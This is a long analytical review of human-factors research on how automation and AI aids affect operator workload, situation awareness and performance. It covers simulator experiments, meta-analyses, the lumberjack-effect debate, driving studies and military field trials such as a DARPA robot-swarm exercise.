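In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of agent transparency with people who managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and a backup. At the lowest level, it gave only basic information about the plans. At the next level it added its reasoning, and at the highest level it also gave its uncertainty. Participants did eight missions at each level, and in three of the eight the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent lacked some information.

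People chose better between the plans as transparency increased, without an increase in workload or response time. The test is useful because people had to decide when to reject the agent's advice, not just whether they liked it. But the experimenters measured performance, trust, usability and workload, not SA, so it is only an inference that people chose better because they understood the situation better.

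Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir systematically reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency. They found a promising effect on SA and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. Wang and colleagues cite the review as evidence that good interfaces can improve SA without raising workload, while Vogl and colleagues cite it in a warning that the drawbacks of an extra panel may outweigh its benefits.

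Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators seems to confirm that warning. In half of the missions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would take over tasks or hand them back. The researchers concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced SA. But most of their own averages point the other way. Here they are, combined across the two ways of handing over tasks, with an asterisk for significant differences:

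| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80* |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5* |
| SAGAT comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70* |
| SAGAT projection | 0.29 | 0.63* |

Workload ratings hardly differed with and without the panel. With the panel, aviators were better at multitasking and spotting warning lights, and their projection was much better, but their comprehension was worse. The researchers mistakenly concluded that projection was better without the panel, apparently because those missions had higher values on a combined statistical score that better projection lowered.

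The panel may still not have helped aviators foresee anything important. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying. The panel also let aviators adjust how the software made decisions, so some of its effects may have come from extra control rather than extra information.

These experiments suggest that explanations can improve decisions without making the work feel harder, particularly when an operator has to accept or reject a recommendation. There is less evidence that they improve SA as a whole. In the invented trial, an AI aid that explained why it had marked a vehicle might help operators reject false alarms. Testers would also need to ask about fuel and position to find out whether reading the explanations distracted operators from the aircraft.

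### What simulators leave out

Short missions are good for studying overload but poor for studying boredom. Parasuraman and colleagues' missions lasted five minutes, and Wang and colleagues sounded a tone when hazards were about to appear. An operator on a real patrol may watch uneventful video for hours with no such warning. An aid that prevents overload in a five-minute test could increase boredom on a long patrol by removing what little the operator had to do.

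A simulator also produces only the failures its designers thought of. Vogl and colleagues set their automation to score about 80% on three of its tasks and 85% on the fourth, so that it worked equally well with each display they compared. A real detection system might score 80% on average but miss nearly everything for an hour in fog, or repeatedly fail to recognise one kind of camouflaged vehicle. Operators who learned to trust it in clear weather could then be in serious trouble, even if they had coped well with occasional errors in the simulator.

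The convoy experiment left out enemy fire, road hazards and difficult terrain, and only three of its 240 participants had served in the armed forces. A comparison between two aids can still hold outside the simulator if danger and inexperience affect both in the same way. But soldiers under fire might have no time to read an explanation that students found helpful at a desk, or might rely on an alert they would otherwise have checked. Repeating the comparison with trained soldiers would remove the doubt about inexperience, but the effect of danger is harder to test, even in live trials, because testers cannot ethically expose people to real fire.

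## Whether automation lowers workload or shifts it

Some researchers think automation lowers workload, because an aid that does part of an operator's job should leave the operator with less to do. They accept that a badly designed system can create new work. Others think automation shifts workload, and they focus on the work that remains. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which may be the hardest parts. The operator also has to watch for faults, although people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and has to take over in an emergency with skills that have faded from lack of practice.

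The idea of "clumsy automation" comes from Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, describes it as automation that reduces workload when workload is already low but becomes a burden when workload is high. For example, a flight computer might leave a pilot with almost nothing to do on a long cruise but need reprogramming when air traffic control changes the runway just before landing.

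### Evidence that automation lowers workload

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by workload, SA or performance. In the second ranking, two conditions got different ranks only if they differed significantly. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if they are opposite.

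Suppose the testers in the invented trial compare three versions of the aid. One does nothing, one marks targets, and one marks targets and reports them. Average workload ratings are 60, 50 and 48, and only the first differs significantly from the others. The three versions form three pairs. In two pairs the more automated version has lower workload, and the third pair is a tie:

τ = (pairs where workload rises − pairs where it falls) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in workload) = (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82

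If the ratings had been 60, 20 and 18, τ would still be −0.82. The method therefore shows how consistently workload changes with automation but not by how much. It also treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so an experiment too small to detect an effect counts as evidence of no effect.

The average results across experiments were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
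| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | <0.001 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Secondary-task performance while it worked | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| SA | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The evidence that more automation lowers workload ratings is weaker than the meta-analysis suggested. The published p-value was 0.056, but the t-statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. Ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change significantly in four. The secondary-task result also suggests that automation lowers workload, but five of its eight experiments found no effect.

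One of the two experiments in which ratings apparently rose is hard to classify. Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a control task while the computer took over different parts of it, such as generating options, selecting one or carrying it out. According to the abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), workload was lower and SA higher when the computer selected the option. In the meta-analysis, however, this experiment has a τ of +0.80, meaning that workload rose with automation. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a single ranking from less to more automation cannot show which function made the difference. Changing that one entry to −0.80 would change the average τ for workload to −0.38 and the one-tailed p to about 0.02.

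The rail experiment by Balfe and colleagues provides clearer evidence, although it had only six participants. All were expert signallers from a large London signal box, and they worked with systems they already used. In the manual condition, they set the route for every train. In the second condition, trains followed fixed routes automatically unless the signaller intervened. In the third, software called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes:

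| System | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Performance score for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75.2% |
| Fixed automatic routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 81.8% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 84.8% |

With the most automated system, performance was best and workload was lowest both before and after the closure. The signallers had all worked in the signal box for at least five years, so unfamiliarity with the manual method probably does not explain the result. The experimenters did not measure SA because no validated measure existed for rail signalling. They also had only one performance score per session, so they could not tell how well the automation handled the closure.

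### From doing to checking

When a machine takes over a task, the operator may have to supervise the machine instead. Balfe and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which rail signallers reported that automation reduced their physical work but may have added mental work, because they had to anticipate what the software would do. Their experiment found some evidence of this. Signallers can place electronic reminders on the track to stop trains from using it, and they also do this to keep the software from making choices they dislike. They spent an average of 13.8 seconds placing reminders with Automatic Route Setting and 2.0 seconds with manual control.

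This extra work added only about 12 seconds, while the software cut the time signallers spent setting routes by 111 seconds, from 127 to 16. Hand movements are a poor measure of mental effort, though. A signaller who sits still and tries to predict the software's next decision may be working hard, and neither figure would show it.

Other experiments suggest that more automation does not always make people readier to respond. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated weapons task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided when to release the weapon. On a monitoring task, people responded faster with partial automation than with full automation. If each step of automation freed more capacity, responses should have been fastest with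 full automation. The slower responses could mean that supervising full automation took more effort, or that people paid less attention because they had so little to do.

Testers can separate these explanations by combining self-reports with eye-tracking. An operator who is working hard to supervise an aid should report high mental demand and effort, while one who has stopped paying attention should report little of either. The inattentive operator should also check the aid's results less often.

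### From quiet periods to peaks

Automation can lower average workload and still make the hardest part of a mission harder. Suppose workload could be measured perfectly on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI aid, an operator in the invented trial has a workload of 50 throughout the 60-minute mission. With it, workload is 30 for 50 minutes. Then haze rolls in, the aid starts marking rocks as vehicles, and workload jumps to 85 for the remaining 10 minutes while the operator rejects false alarms. The average with the aid is:

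(50 × 30 + 10 × 85)/60 = 39

With the aid, average workload falls by 11 points and peak workload rises by 35, so whether a researcher concludes that the aid lowers or raises workload depends on which measure they report. If operators start to miss targets at a workload of 80, they risk missing them for 10 minutes of the mission with the aid and at no point without it.

The NASA-TLX might indicate either result. An operator who rates the mission by its average will give a lower score with the aid, and one who remembers mainly the worst moment will give a higher one. If the rating is a mixture in which the peak has weight w, the operator with the aid will give:

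39 + (85 − 39) × w

This exceeds 50 when w is more than about 0.24, so the aid will look worse than no aid if the peak determines more than about a quarter of the rating. Researchers do not know how people combine the moments of a mission into one score, so the testers could not infer what happened from the NASA-TLX score.

Other measures are more likely to find the peak, if the testers analyse them minute by minute:

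| Measure | Chance of detecting the 10-minute peak |
|---|---|
| Rating every five minutes | Good: two of the 12 ratings fall in the peak, unless the operator is too busy to answer |
| DRT signal every four seconds | Good: about 150 signals fall in the peak, but testers must count missed ones |
| Five messages from headquarters at random times | About 60% that at least one arrives during the peak |
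| Three random SAGAT freezes | About 40% that at least one occurs during the peak, and it would show a loss of SA, not workload |
| Eye and heart signals | Fair: they cover the whole peak, but the haze itself could change the pupils |
| Final mission score | Poor, unless the operator misses enough targets to affect it |

Even when testers measure workload frequently, averaging over the whole mission can hide a peak. If an operator's reaction time is 400 milliseconds for 50 minutes and 700 for 10 minutes, the average is 450, which might be no slower than the operator's average without the aid. Testers should report both the overall average and the highest five-minute average, and decide before the trial how they will calculate them.

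The rail experiment is one of the few that show what happened to both. After the platform closed, workload more than doubled with Automatic Route Setting, from 1.77 to 3.69, while it rose by about a quarter with manual control. Balfe and colleagues describe the steep rise as characteristic of clumsy automation and suggest that the signallers had to make an effort to re-engage. But workload was still lower with the software than without it, by 1.8 points in the busy period after the closure, compared with 2.6 points in the quiet period before it. By Wiener's standard, automation is clumsy only if it becomes a burden when people are busiest, and these averages show no sign of that.

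A harder disruption might have produced a different result. The experimenters chose a closure that needed little communication, because extra calls could have raised workload and masked the effects of the automation. For ethical reasons, they avoided disruptions in which a signaller might misapply the railway's rules. They also observed only the first 15 minutes. In real disruptions, delays can spread for hours, and signallers in the earlier interviews had said the automation did not reduce their workload at such times.

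### From one person to another

An aid can help the person who uses it and make more work for someone else. Suppose four operators in a larger version of the invented trial send their reports to one commander. The aid lowers each operator's workload rating from 50 to 40, but they also send twice as many reports, which raises the commander's rating from 45 to 75. The average for the five people falls from 49 to 47. Testers who looked only at the average would see a small improvement and miss the increase in the commander's workload.

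There is little evidence that automation shifts workload from one person to another. Neither Stevenson's convoy experiment nor Mullins and Fiore's experiment with soldiers showed one person's workload rising as another's fell. Testers can detect such a shift with almost any workload measure, as long as they use it on everyone the system affects, including people who never use the system.

### From saved effort to more vehicles

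An organisation can also cancel the reduction in workload by giving each operator more to do. Suppose each aircraft needs 12 seconds of attention per minute without the aid and 8 seconds with it. The aid then lowers the time ratio for an operator with four aircraft from 48/60 = 0.8 to 32/60 = 0.53. If the commander then assigns six aircraft to each operator, the ratio returns to 0.8, so workload is as high as before the aid, although each operator now searches with 50% more aircraft.

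The aid lowered workload per aircraft by a third but did not lower workload per operator, so whether it failed to reduce workload depends on which of the two is measured. The result per operator came from the commander's decision, so an experiment that keeps the number of aircraft fixed cannot predict it.

The extra aircraft also make a failure of the aid more serious. Without it, six aircraft need 72 seconds of attention per minute, a ratio of 1.2, so some work will not get done. With four aircraft, the ratio would only return to its original 0.8. Testers should therefore try the aid with the number of aircraft the force intends to assign, then switch it off without warning.

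### The lumberjack dispute

The 2014 meta-analysis found that more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also reduce SA and therefore make failures more damaging.

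The meta-analysis suggested that the danger is greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. The average τ for that measure was −0.90 in those two, compared with −0.34 across all experiments. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible because people who choose actions themselves have a reason to keep track of the situation, but two closely related experiments are little evidence for a design rule.

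Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to professionals in complex jobs. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants who were not students. Those four did not consistently support the prediction. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Three of the four measured SA, and none found that automation affected it.

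The argument about realism is good, but the lack of effects in these experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking method records a zero whenever a difference is not significant. Professionals are hard to recruit, so experiments with them tend to be small, and small experiments produce many non-significant differences even when automation has an effect.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. A computerised system helped the crews carry out test procedures under four conditions, ranging from manual to highly automated. SA rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Workload did not fall significantly, and the crews did not handle failures significantly worse.

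Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- What failed: the experimenters made a valve in the plant fail, while the system that supported the operators kept working. The lumberjack prediction concerns the failure of the automation itself.
- How they measured SA: operators judged which plant measurements were most important at the time. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
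- Ratings: operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop supported the prediction, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Statistical power: there were only eight crews.
- Routine performance: the experiment did not measure it, so it could not test whether good routine performance comes at the price of bad performance after a failure.

The objection that the equipment failed, rather than the support system, settles one part of the dispute. A system that helps operators diagnose a broken valve might well make them better at diagnosing it, but we would learn nothing from that about what happens when the system itself gives wrong advice. The objection does not explain the workload findings, because the support system worked throughout and should have reduced workload if the prediction was right.

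The objection about SA is also persuasive. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation on what appears to be the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure on the grounds that it had responded to differences between scenarios in other work. That is evidence of sensitivity, but a test of general plant knowledge could also respond to such differences. Standard SAGAT questions about the current state of valves and pumps would have been a better test.

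The presentation also contains the figures needed to judge the ratings. The result for SA was F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05, and the result for the out-of-the-loop ratings was F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01. These can be compared by partial eta squared, the share of the remaining variation that the degree of automation accounts for:

partial η² = 3F/(3F + 63)

This gives 0.11 for SA and 0.20 for the ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning list 0.30 for SA, but that figure comes from a test for a straight-line trend and is not comparable with the 0.20. On the same basis, the effect on ratings, which supported the lumberjack prediction, was larger than the effect on SA, which contradicted it. Ratings have their own weaknesses, since operators may expect to feel less involved when a machine does more, but it is hard to justify basing the conclusion on the smaller effect.

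Low statistical power could explain the missing effects on workload and failures. If each of the eight crews contributed one score per condition, a comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. That standard deviation is 15.5 points in the invented trial, so using its figures, the aid would have to lower workload ratings by about 18 points to have that chance of detection. A useful reduction of 10 points would usually go undetected. Low power cannot explain why SA rose, but a result with a p-value of 0.05 needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

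In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that there was no good evidence for the prediction in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had described its relevance to such work as an open question. These positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning say that nobody has shown the effect in professionals, while Wickens and colleagues say that nobody has properly tested it in them.

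In 2024 researchers debated what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification based partly on aviation accidents, in which automation had failed in much more complicated ways than it does in most experiments. It might misread a faulty sensor, hide a problem by compensating for it, or enter a mode that the crew did not know about. Other researchers responded with 15 commentaries. Among the respondents, Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to 93 failures from driving experiments and found that 82 involved an unexpected or hidden mode. Shayne Loft pointed out that participants in experiments usually face a fixed number of failures at random times, so they cannot learn when the automation is likely to fail.

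Loft's point matters for military aids because operators who know that an aid does badly in haze can check it more carefully when haze appears, which might reduce the harm from a high degree of automation. An experiment with random failures gives operators no chance to do this and may exaggerate the danger. Loft also recommended Bayesian statistics, which can be used to compare the evidence for no effect with the evidence for an effect of a given size. This would have helped in the nuclear experiment, although data from eight crews might not have been enough to distinguish between the two possibilities.

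None of the commentators in the 2024 round defended the usual way of staging failures, so there was some agreement about how to run future experiments. The round provided no new evidence on whether automation lowers workload.

### What driving experiments add

Researchers have studied automation in cars far more often than in control rooms or uncrewed vehicles. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, 2014) reviewed experiments on adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance while the driver steers, and on cars they classed as highly automated because they also steered. Across 32 studies, most of them in simulators, the average workload rating was 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 in a highly automated car. Ratings were lower in the highly automated car in all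 15 studies that compared it with manual driving.

The size of the reduction varied greatly. In six simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, highly automated driving lowered ratings by an average of 46 points. In the other nine studies, it lowered them by about 10. Drivers in the six experiments also compared figures on a display whenever they had time, and automation may have helped them more because they had this second task. But the six experiments shared other features, including the researchers who ran them, so the second task may not be the reason.

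Secondary-task results partly support the view that automation lowers workload. Compared with manual driving, drivers completed 12% more tasks on a display when using adaptive cruise control and 161% more in a highly automated car. But experiments with tasks that did not require looking, such as remembering words or adding numbers, found no significant benefit from either system. The automation seems to have freed drivers' eyes more than their capacity to think, as multiple resource theory would predict. A tester who used only a visual secondary task would therefore overestimate an operator's spare capacity for talking to headquarters.

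Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, reached a different conclusion. They analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants, limited to systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to supervise constantly. They expressed the difference between manual and automated driving in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that manual driving had higher workload:

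| Measure of workload | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Physiological signals | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Behaviour, mostly DRT reaction times | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

Vasta and Biondi concluded that supervising the automation and driving manually probably impose similar workloads. The overall average does not establish this, because it combines ratings that tend towards lower workload under automation with reaction times that suggest slightly higher workload. Drivers also react slowly when they are bored, so slow reactions may not mean higher workload. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, so some studies with no significant difference are probably missing.

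The most useful result came from separating studies by whether drivers had a second task. Workload ratings were clearly higher for manual than automated driving when drivers did a second task in both conditions (0.58), but almost the same when they had no second task (0.06). This matches the pattern in the older experiments. If supervising takes less capacity than driving, people may notice the difference only when another task needs that capacity. An operator of uncrewed aircraft who also answers messages would then benefit more from automation than one who only watches the aircraft.

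The requirement to supervise may explain some of the remaining difference between the reviews. A driver who must watch the road no longer steers but has to check the automation instead, which a driver who can read a book does not have to do. But the two reviews did not separate these cases cleanly. Both include experiments by Damböck and colleagues and by Saxby and colleagues, which the first review classifies as highly automated driving and the second as partially automated driving. Vasta and Biondi also included many later studies on real roads and used reaction times and physiological signals as well as ratings.

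Drivers' SA depends partly on how they use the attention that automation frees. In a real military vehicle that followed a convoy automatically, 12 people who had been told to look for objects found 47% of them, compared with 39% when they drove manually. In a simulator study with no such instruction, people spent 32.5% of their time with a DVD player in a highly automated car, compared with 2.6% when they drove manually. De Winter and colleagues concluded that automation improved SA when drivers used the time to search their surroundings and reduced it when they did something unrelated. Averaging results across both kinds of study would obscure this difference.

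Drivers of automated cars also tended to respond late when something went wrong. When the car ahead braked hard just as the automation failed, one group took 1.60 seconds to brake after looking at the hazard, compared with 0.85 seconds in manual driving. In another experiment, though, inattentive drivers who were warned five or seven seconds in advance avoided a stationary object. The lumberjack effect may therefore depend heavily on whether the automation can detect an impending failure. An AI aid that fails to detect a camouflaged vehicle cannot give such a warning.

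### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of the conflicting results can all be true because they concern different quantities. Stapel and colleagues tested 16 drivers with three measures in an experiment included in Vasta and Biondi's review. Automation lowered the drivers' workload ratings overall, mainly among those who already had experience with it, but slowed their reactions on the detection response task (DRT) and made no difference to their heart rate. The ratings measure how taxed drivers felt, and the reaction times measure how quickly they could respond to something else. Testing more drivers would make both measures more precise but wouldn't make them agree. Average and peak workload also differ, as do workload per aircraft and per operator, so researchers can resolve these conflicts by saying which quantity they mean.

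Even if researchers all used the same measures, they would still disagree about whether supervising automation for hours becomes more demanding than doing the job manually. Saxby and colleagues found no difference in workload ratings between manual and automated driving after 10 minutes, but lower ratings with automation after 50. Kim and colleagues, who tested eight drivers on real roads for about 95 minutes, found higher ratings with automation and attributed them to prolonged supervision. The studies used different cars, tasks and people, and eight drivers are too few to settle the question. An experiment could do so by having the same trained operators work for several hours both with and without automation and rate their workload at regular intervals.

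The second is whether a higher degree of automation makes professionals worse at handling its failures. Testers could extend the invented trial by comparing the aid that only marks targets with one that also decides which targets to report. Near the end of some missions, both aids would start missing the same kind of vehicle, without warning. The lumberjack prediction is that operators with the second aid will take longer to notice and will miss more vehicles, even if they did better before the failure. To test Jamieson and Skraaning's objection fairly, the trial would need experienced operators and a failure that the real aid could produce.

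## Field trials and operational tests

In a field trial, operators direct real vehicles in real weather, and equipment fails unexpectedly. The results are more realistic than a simulator's but harder to interpret. Testers can't freeze an aircraft in flight to ask questions, they may not know the true situation themselves, and they rarely get enough runs for chance differences to average out.

Changing conditions can distort a comparison no matter how many people take part. Suppose testers in an outdoor trial fly all the missions with the AI aid on Monday and all the missions without it on Tuesday. If wind and technical faults shift everyone's ratings from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the two days has a random error with a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points. Adding operators would not reduce this error, because they would all fly on the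 same two days. Flying both kinds of mission every day, and alternating which comes first, would remove most of it.

### Adapting the measures

Rating scales need the least adaptation for field use. Pilots can use the Bedford scale in flight, and its wording gives each rating a practical meaning. In the version that Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces, a pilot who found the workload intolerable but finished the task chooses 7, 8 or 9, and one who had to abandon the task chooses 10. Testers can also ask for ratings by radio at regular intervals, and should record every unanswered request.

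Testers have to ask questions about the situation while the mission continues, as in SPAM, and they need some way to mark the answers. They can put GPS receivers on the vehicles and place the targets themselves, but their records may still differ from what the operator could see. Suppose an operator says that aircraft 3 has 30% of its fuel left. The display also shows 30%, but the data link failed some minutes ago and the tank is down to 22%. The operator has read the display correctly but is wrong about the aircraft. Testers should therefore mark each answer against both the display and the aircraft's actual state, because a better data link, not more training, would fix this mistake.

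An artificial secondary task can be dangerous in a real aircraft if it distracts the pilot from a problem. Radio messages are safer because pilots already expect them. Testers can script a few ordinary requests, send them at the same points in every mission and time the replies. They need to record when each message arrived as well as when they sent it, or they will mistake delays caused by a weak radio signal for signs of high workload.

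Eye and body sensors have to fit under a helmet or a headset and keep working in cold, sunlight and vibration. Light, stress and other factors can also change the signals, and these are harder to control outdoors. Testers need an accurate log of events so that they can check what was happening when a signal changed.

Conversations between crew members can also provide data on workload and SA. Huang and colleagues proposed measuring both in robotic vehicle crews from the crews' interactions, for example by logging how much of each person's time was taken up. Such a log could show that one overworked person was holding up the team. However, the researchers had no access to working vehicles or experienced crews, and said the measures still needed testing.

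Testers have few runs available, so they have to choose them carefully. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Army, recommends realistic scenarios that include mentally demanding situations and unusual cases near the limits of what the technology can handle. It also recommends using several complementary measures of workload and SA. Having several is especially useful in the field, where any one measure may fail.

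### One commander and a swarm of robots

OFFSET, a US military research programme, produced an unusually detailed record of workload in the field. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it to develop large swarms of small ground robots and drones for urban combat. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two teams sent their swarms into a mock town to find and secure targets. Printed tags represented clues, explosives, enemies and civilians. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth until it reached a "medic".

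Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. Each wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander started a mission plan that the team had prepared, then gave further orders, such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable robots for each order, and the robots planned their own routes.

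The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined mental, auditory, speech, physical and visual workload into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100. It classed scores of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter said a single word, such as "cognitive", and the commander rated that kind of workload from 1 to 7. The commanders also rated their stress and fatigue.

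The researchers collected data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The published figure of 3.2% divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The average estimate was 46.6, and the average of the commanders' own ratings, converted to a similar scale, was 33. The same score may not represent the same workload on both scales, so the gap between these averages does not show that commanders underestimated their workload.

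Three of the shifts show how much conditions varied:

| Shift | Conditions | Average estimate | Average self-rating | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Visitors watched the first 35 minutes; 91 real robots, with 30 virtual ones added later | 50.5 | 43.9 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | High winds and network failures; only virtual robots for part of the shift | 50.3 | 32.7 | 6.1% |
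| 18 November, afternoon | Two commanders shared 140 real and 50 virtual robots; data from one of them | 42.2 | 37.5 | 0% |

On 16 November, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload while the visitors watched, and 5% did after they left. The team wanted to impress the visitors by keeping as many robots moving as possible, so the commander stepped in to free blocked robots sooner than usual. The commander also rated stress at 6 out of 7 for much of this period. Stress affects heartbeat and breathing, and Adams and colleagues concluded that it had inflated the estimates of physical workload, so some of the apparent overload may have been due to stress. At the start of the shift, the algorithm estimated physical workload at 61 out of 100, while the commander rated it 2 out of 7.

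The longest overload came on 17 November and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The network had been failing, and the commander was trying to get 30 virtual robots to accept orders. By this measure, the breakdown was harder on the commander than a large working swarm. The self-ratings did not capture the overload. The commander was too distracted to give the rating due just before it, and the next one, two minutes after it ended, was only 30 out of 100.

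### How far to trust the workload estimates

Much of the data behind the estimates was missing. The commanders worked mostly from a headset display, which had no eye-tracker and couldn't be worn with a separate one, so the researchers filled in visual workload with a constant from a model of someone supervising one large drone. They did the same for speech in six of the twelve shifts. The noise meter kept failing because of a factory setting, and even in the five shifts with some good readings it captured only 22% of the data. The researchers replaced the rest with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the good readings. Noise affected the estimates of both auditory and mental workload.

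Filling the gaps with a constant gives a plausible average but hides changes from moment to moment, such as a rise when the commander is searching the display or a fall when there is nothing to see. In the last shift, one commander was idle for some time while a colleague prepared the mission plan, yet the workload estimates were about 35, well inside the normal range. The absence of underload in the results is therefore weak evidence that the commanders always had enough to do.

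Adams and colleagues argue that the algorithm was sensitive, because its estimates rose when commanders had more to do. They support this by matching peaks in the estimates to events in the logs. This is reasonable, but a busy shift usually contains some event that could explain a peak. Predicting from the logs when workload should rise, then checking the estimates, would be more convincing.

The algorithm's highest average workload estimate for any shift, 51.9, came from an hour in the hotel with 26 virtual robots, even though the commander's own ratings were the lowest of the exercise. For three other shifts, the researchers published 33 self-ratings with the algorithm's estimates for the same minutes. The correlations between the two were −0.57 on 16 November, 0.49 on 17 November and 0.11 on 18 November. These figures are imprecise because each shift had only 10 to 13 pairs, but they do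 not consistently show that commanders felt busier when the algorithm estimated a higher workload.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" The exercise shows that one person can dispatch dozens of real robots in a short time and keep directing a swarm for up to about three hours. But the total of 100 depends on counting virtual robots. On 16 November, a single commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and virtual ones later brought the total to 103. More than 100 real robots were available in the final shift, but two commanders shared them.

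Colleagues also helped the commanders by changing batteries, watching for safety hazards, reviving disabled drones and running the software that assigned robots to orders. The tags made targets far easier to recognise than real people and weapons would be. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions, but the team published no mission score and no comparison with a smaller swarm, so readers can't tell whether commanders performed worse with 100 robots than they would have with 30.

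The two commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Their success shows that the task can be done, but an army needs to know how many of its soldiers could do it. Even if the two had been picked at random from trained soldiers, two successes out of two would be compatible with a success rate as low as 22%, since 0.22² is about 0.05. The 12,181 estimates don't help, because they all come from the same two people. They also aren't independent, since each used 30 seconds of data and a new one came every five seconds.

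The trial did not measure SA, though one commander's comments suggest that it was sometimes poor. When position reports arrived at least 30 seconds late, the commander kept giving orders and later said, "We were flying blind." In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 5 metres per second could move 150 metres from its displayed position. Researchers cannot detect this problem from workload estimates, because giving orders based on old information is not necessarily harder than giving them based on current information.

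Of the two commanders who shared a shift, one said that having a partner lowered workload, while the other reported more work because they had to keep each other informed and work out whose orders had caused what. The researchers had workload data only for the commander who found the shift easier. Testing whether sharing command reduces workload would require sensors and ratings for both people.

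### An AI assistant in the cockpit

The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Stanford University have tested an AI assistant in a real aircraft. It runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals for the pilot when something goes wrong. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. FlightGlobal describes the pilots as test-pilot students. The researchers wanted to find out how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the ability to diagnose confusing failures.

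The team was still analysing the data in January 2026 and planned to publish a paper. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so the trial does not yet show whether the assistant reduces workload.

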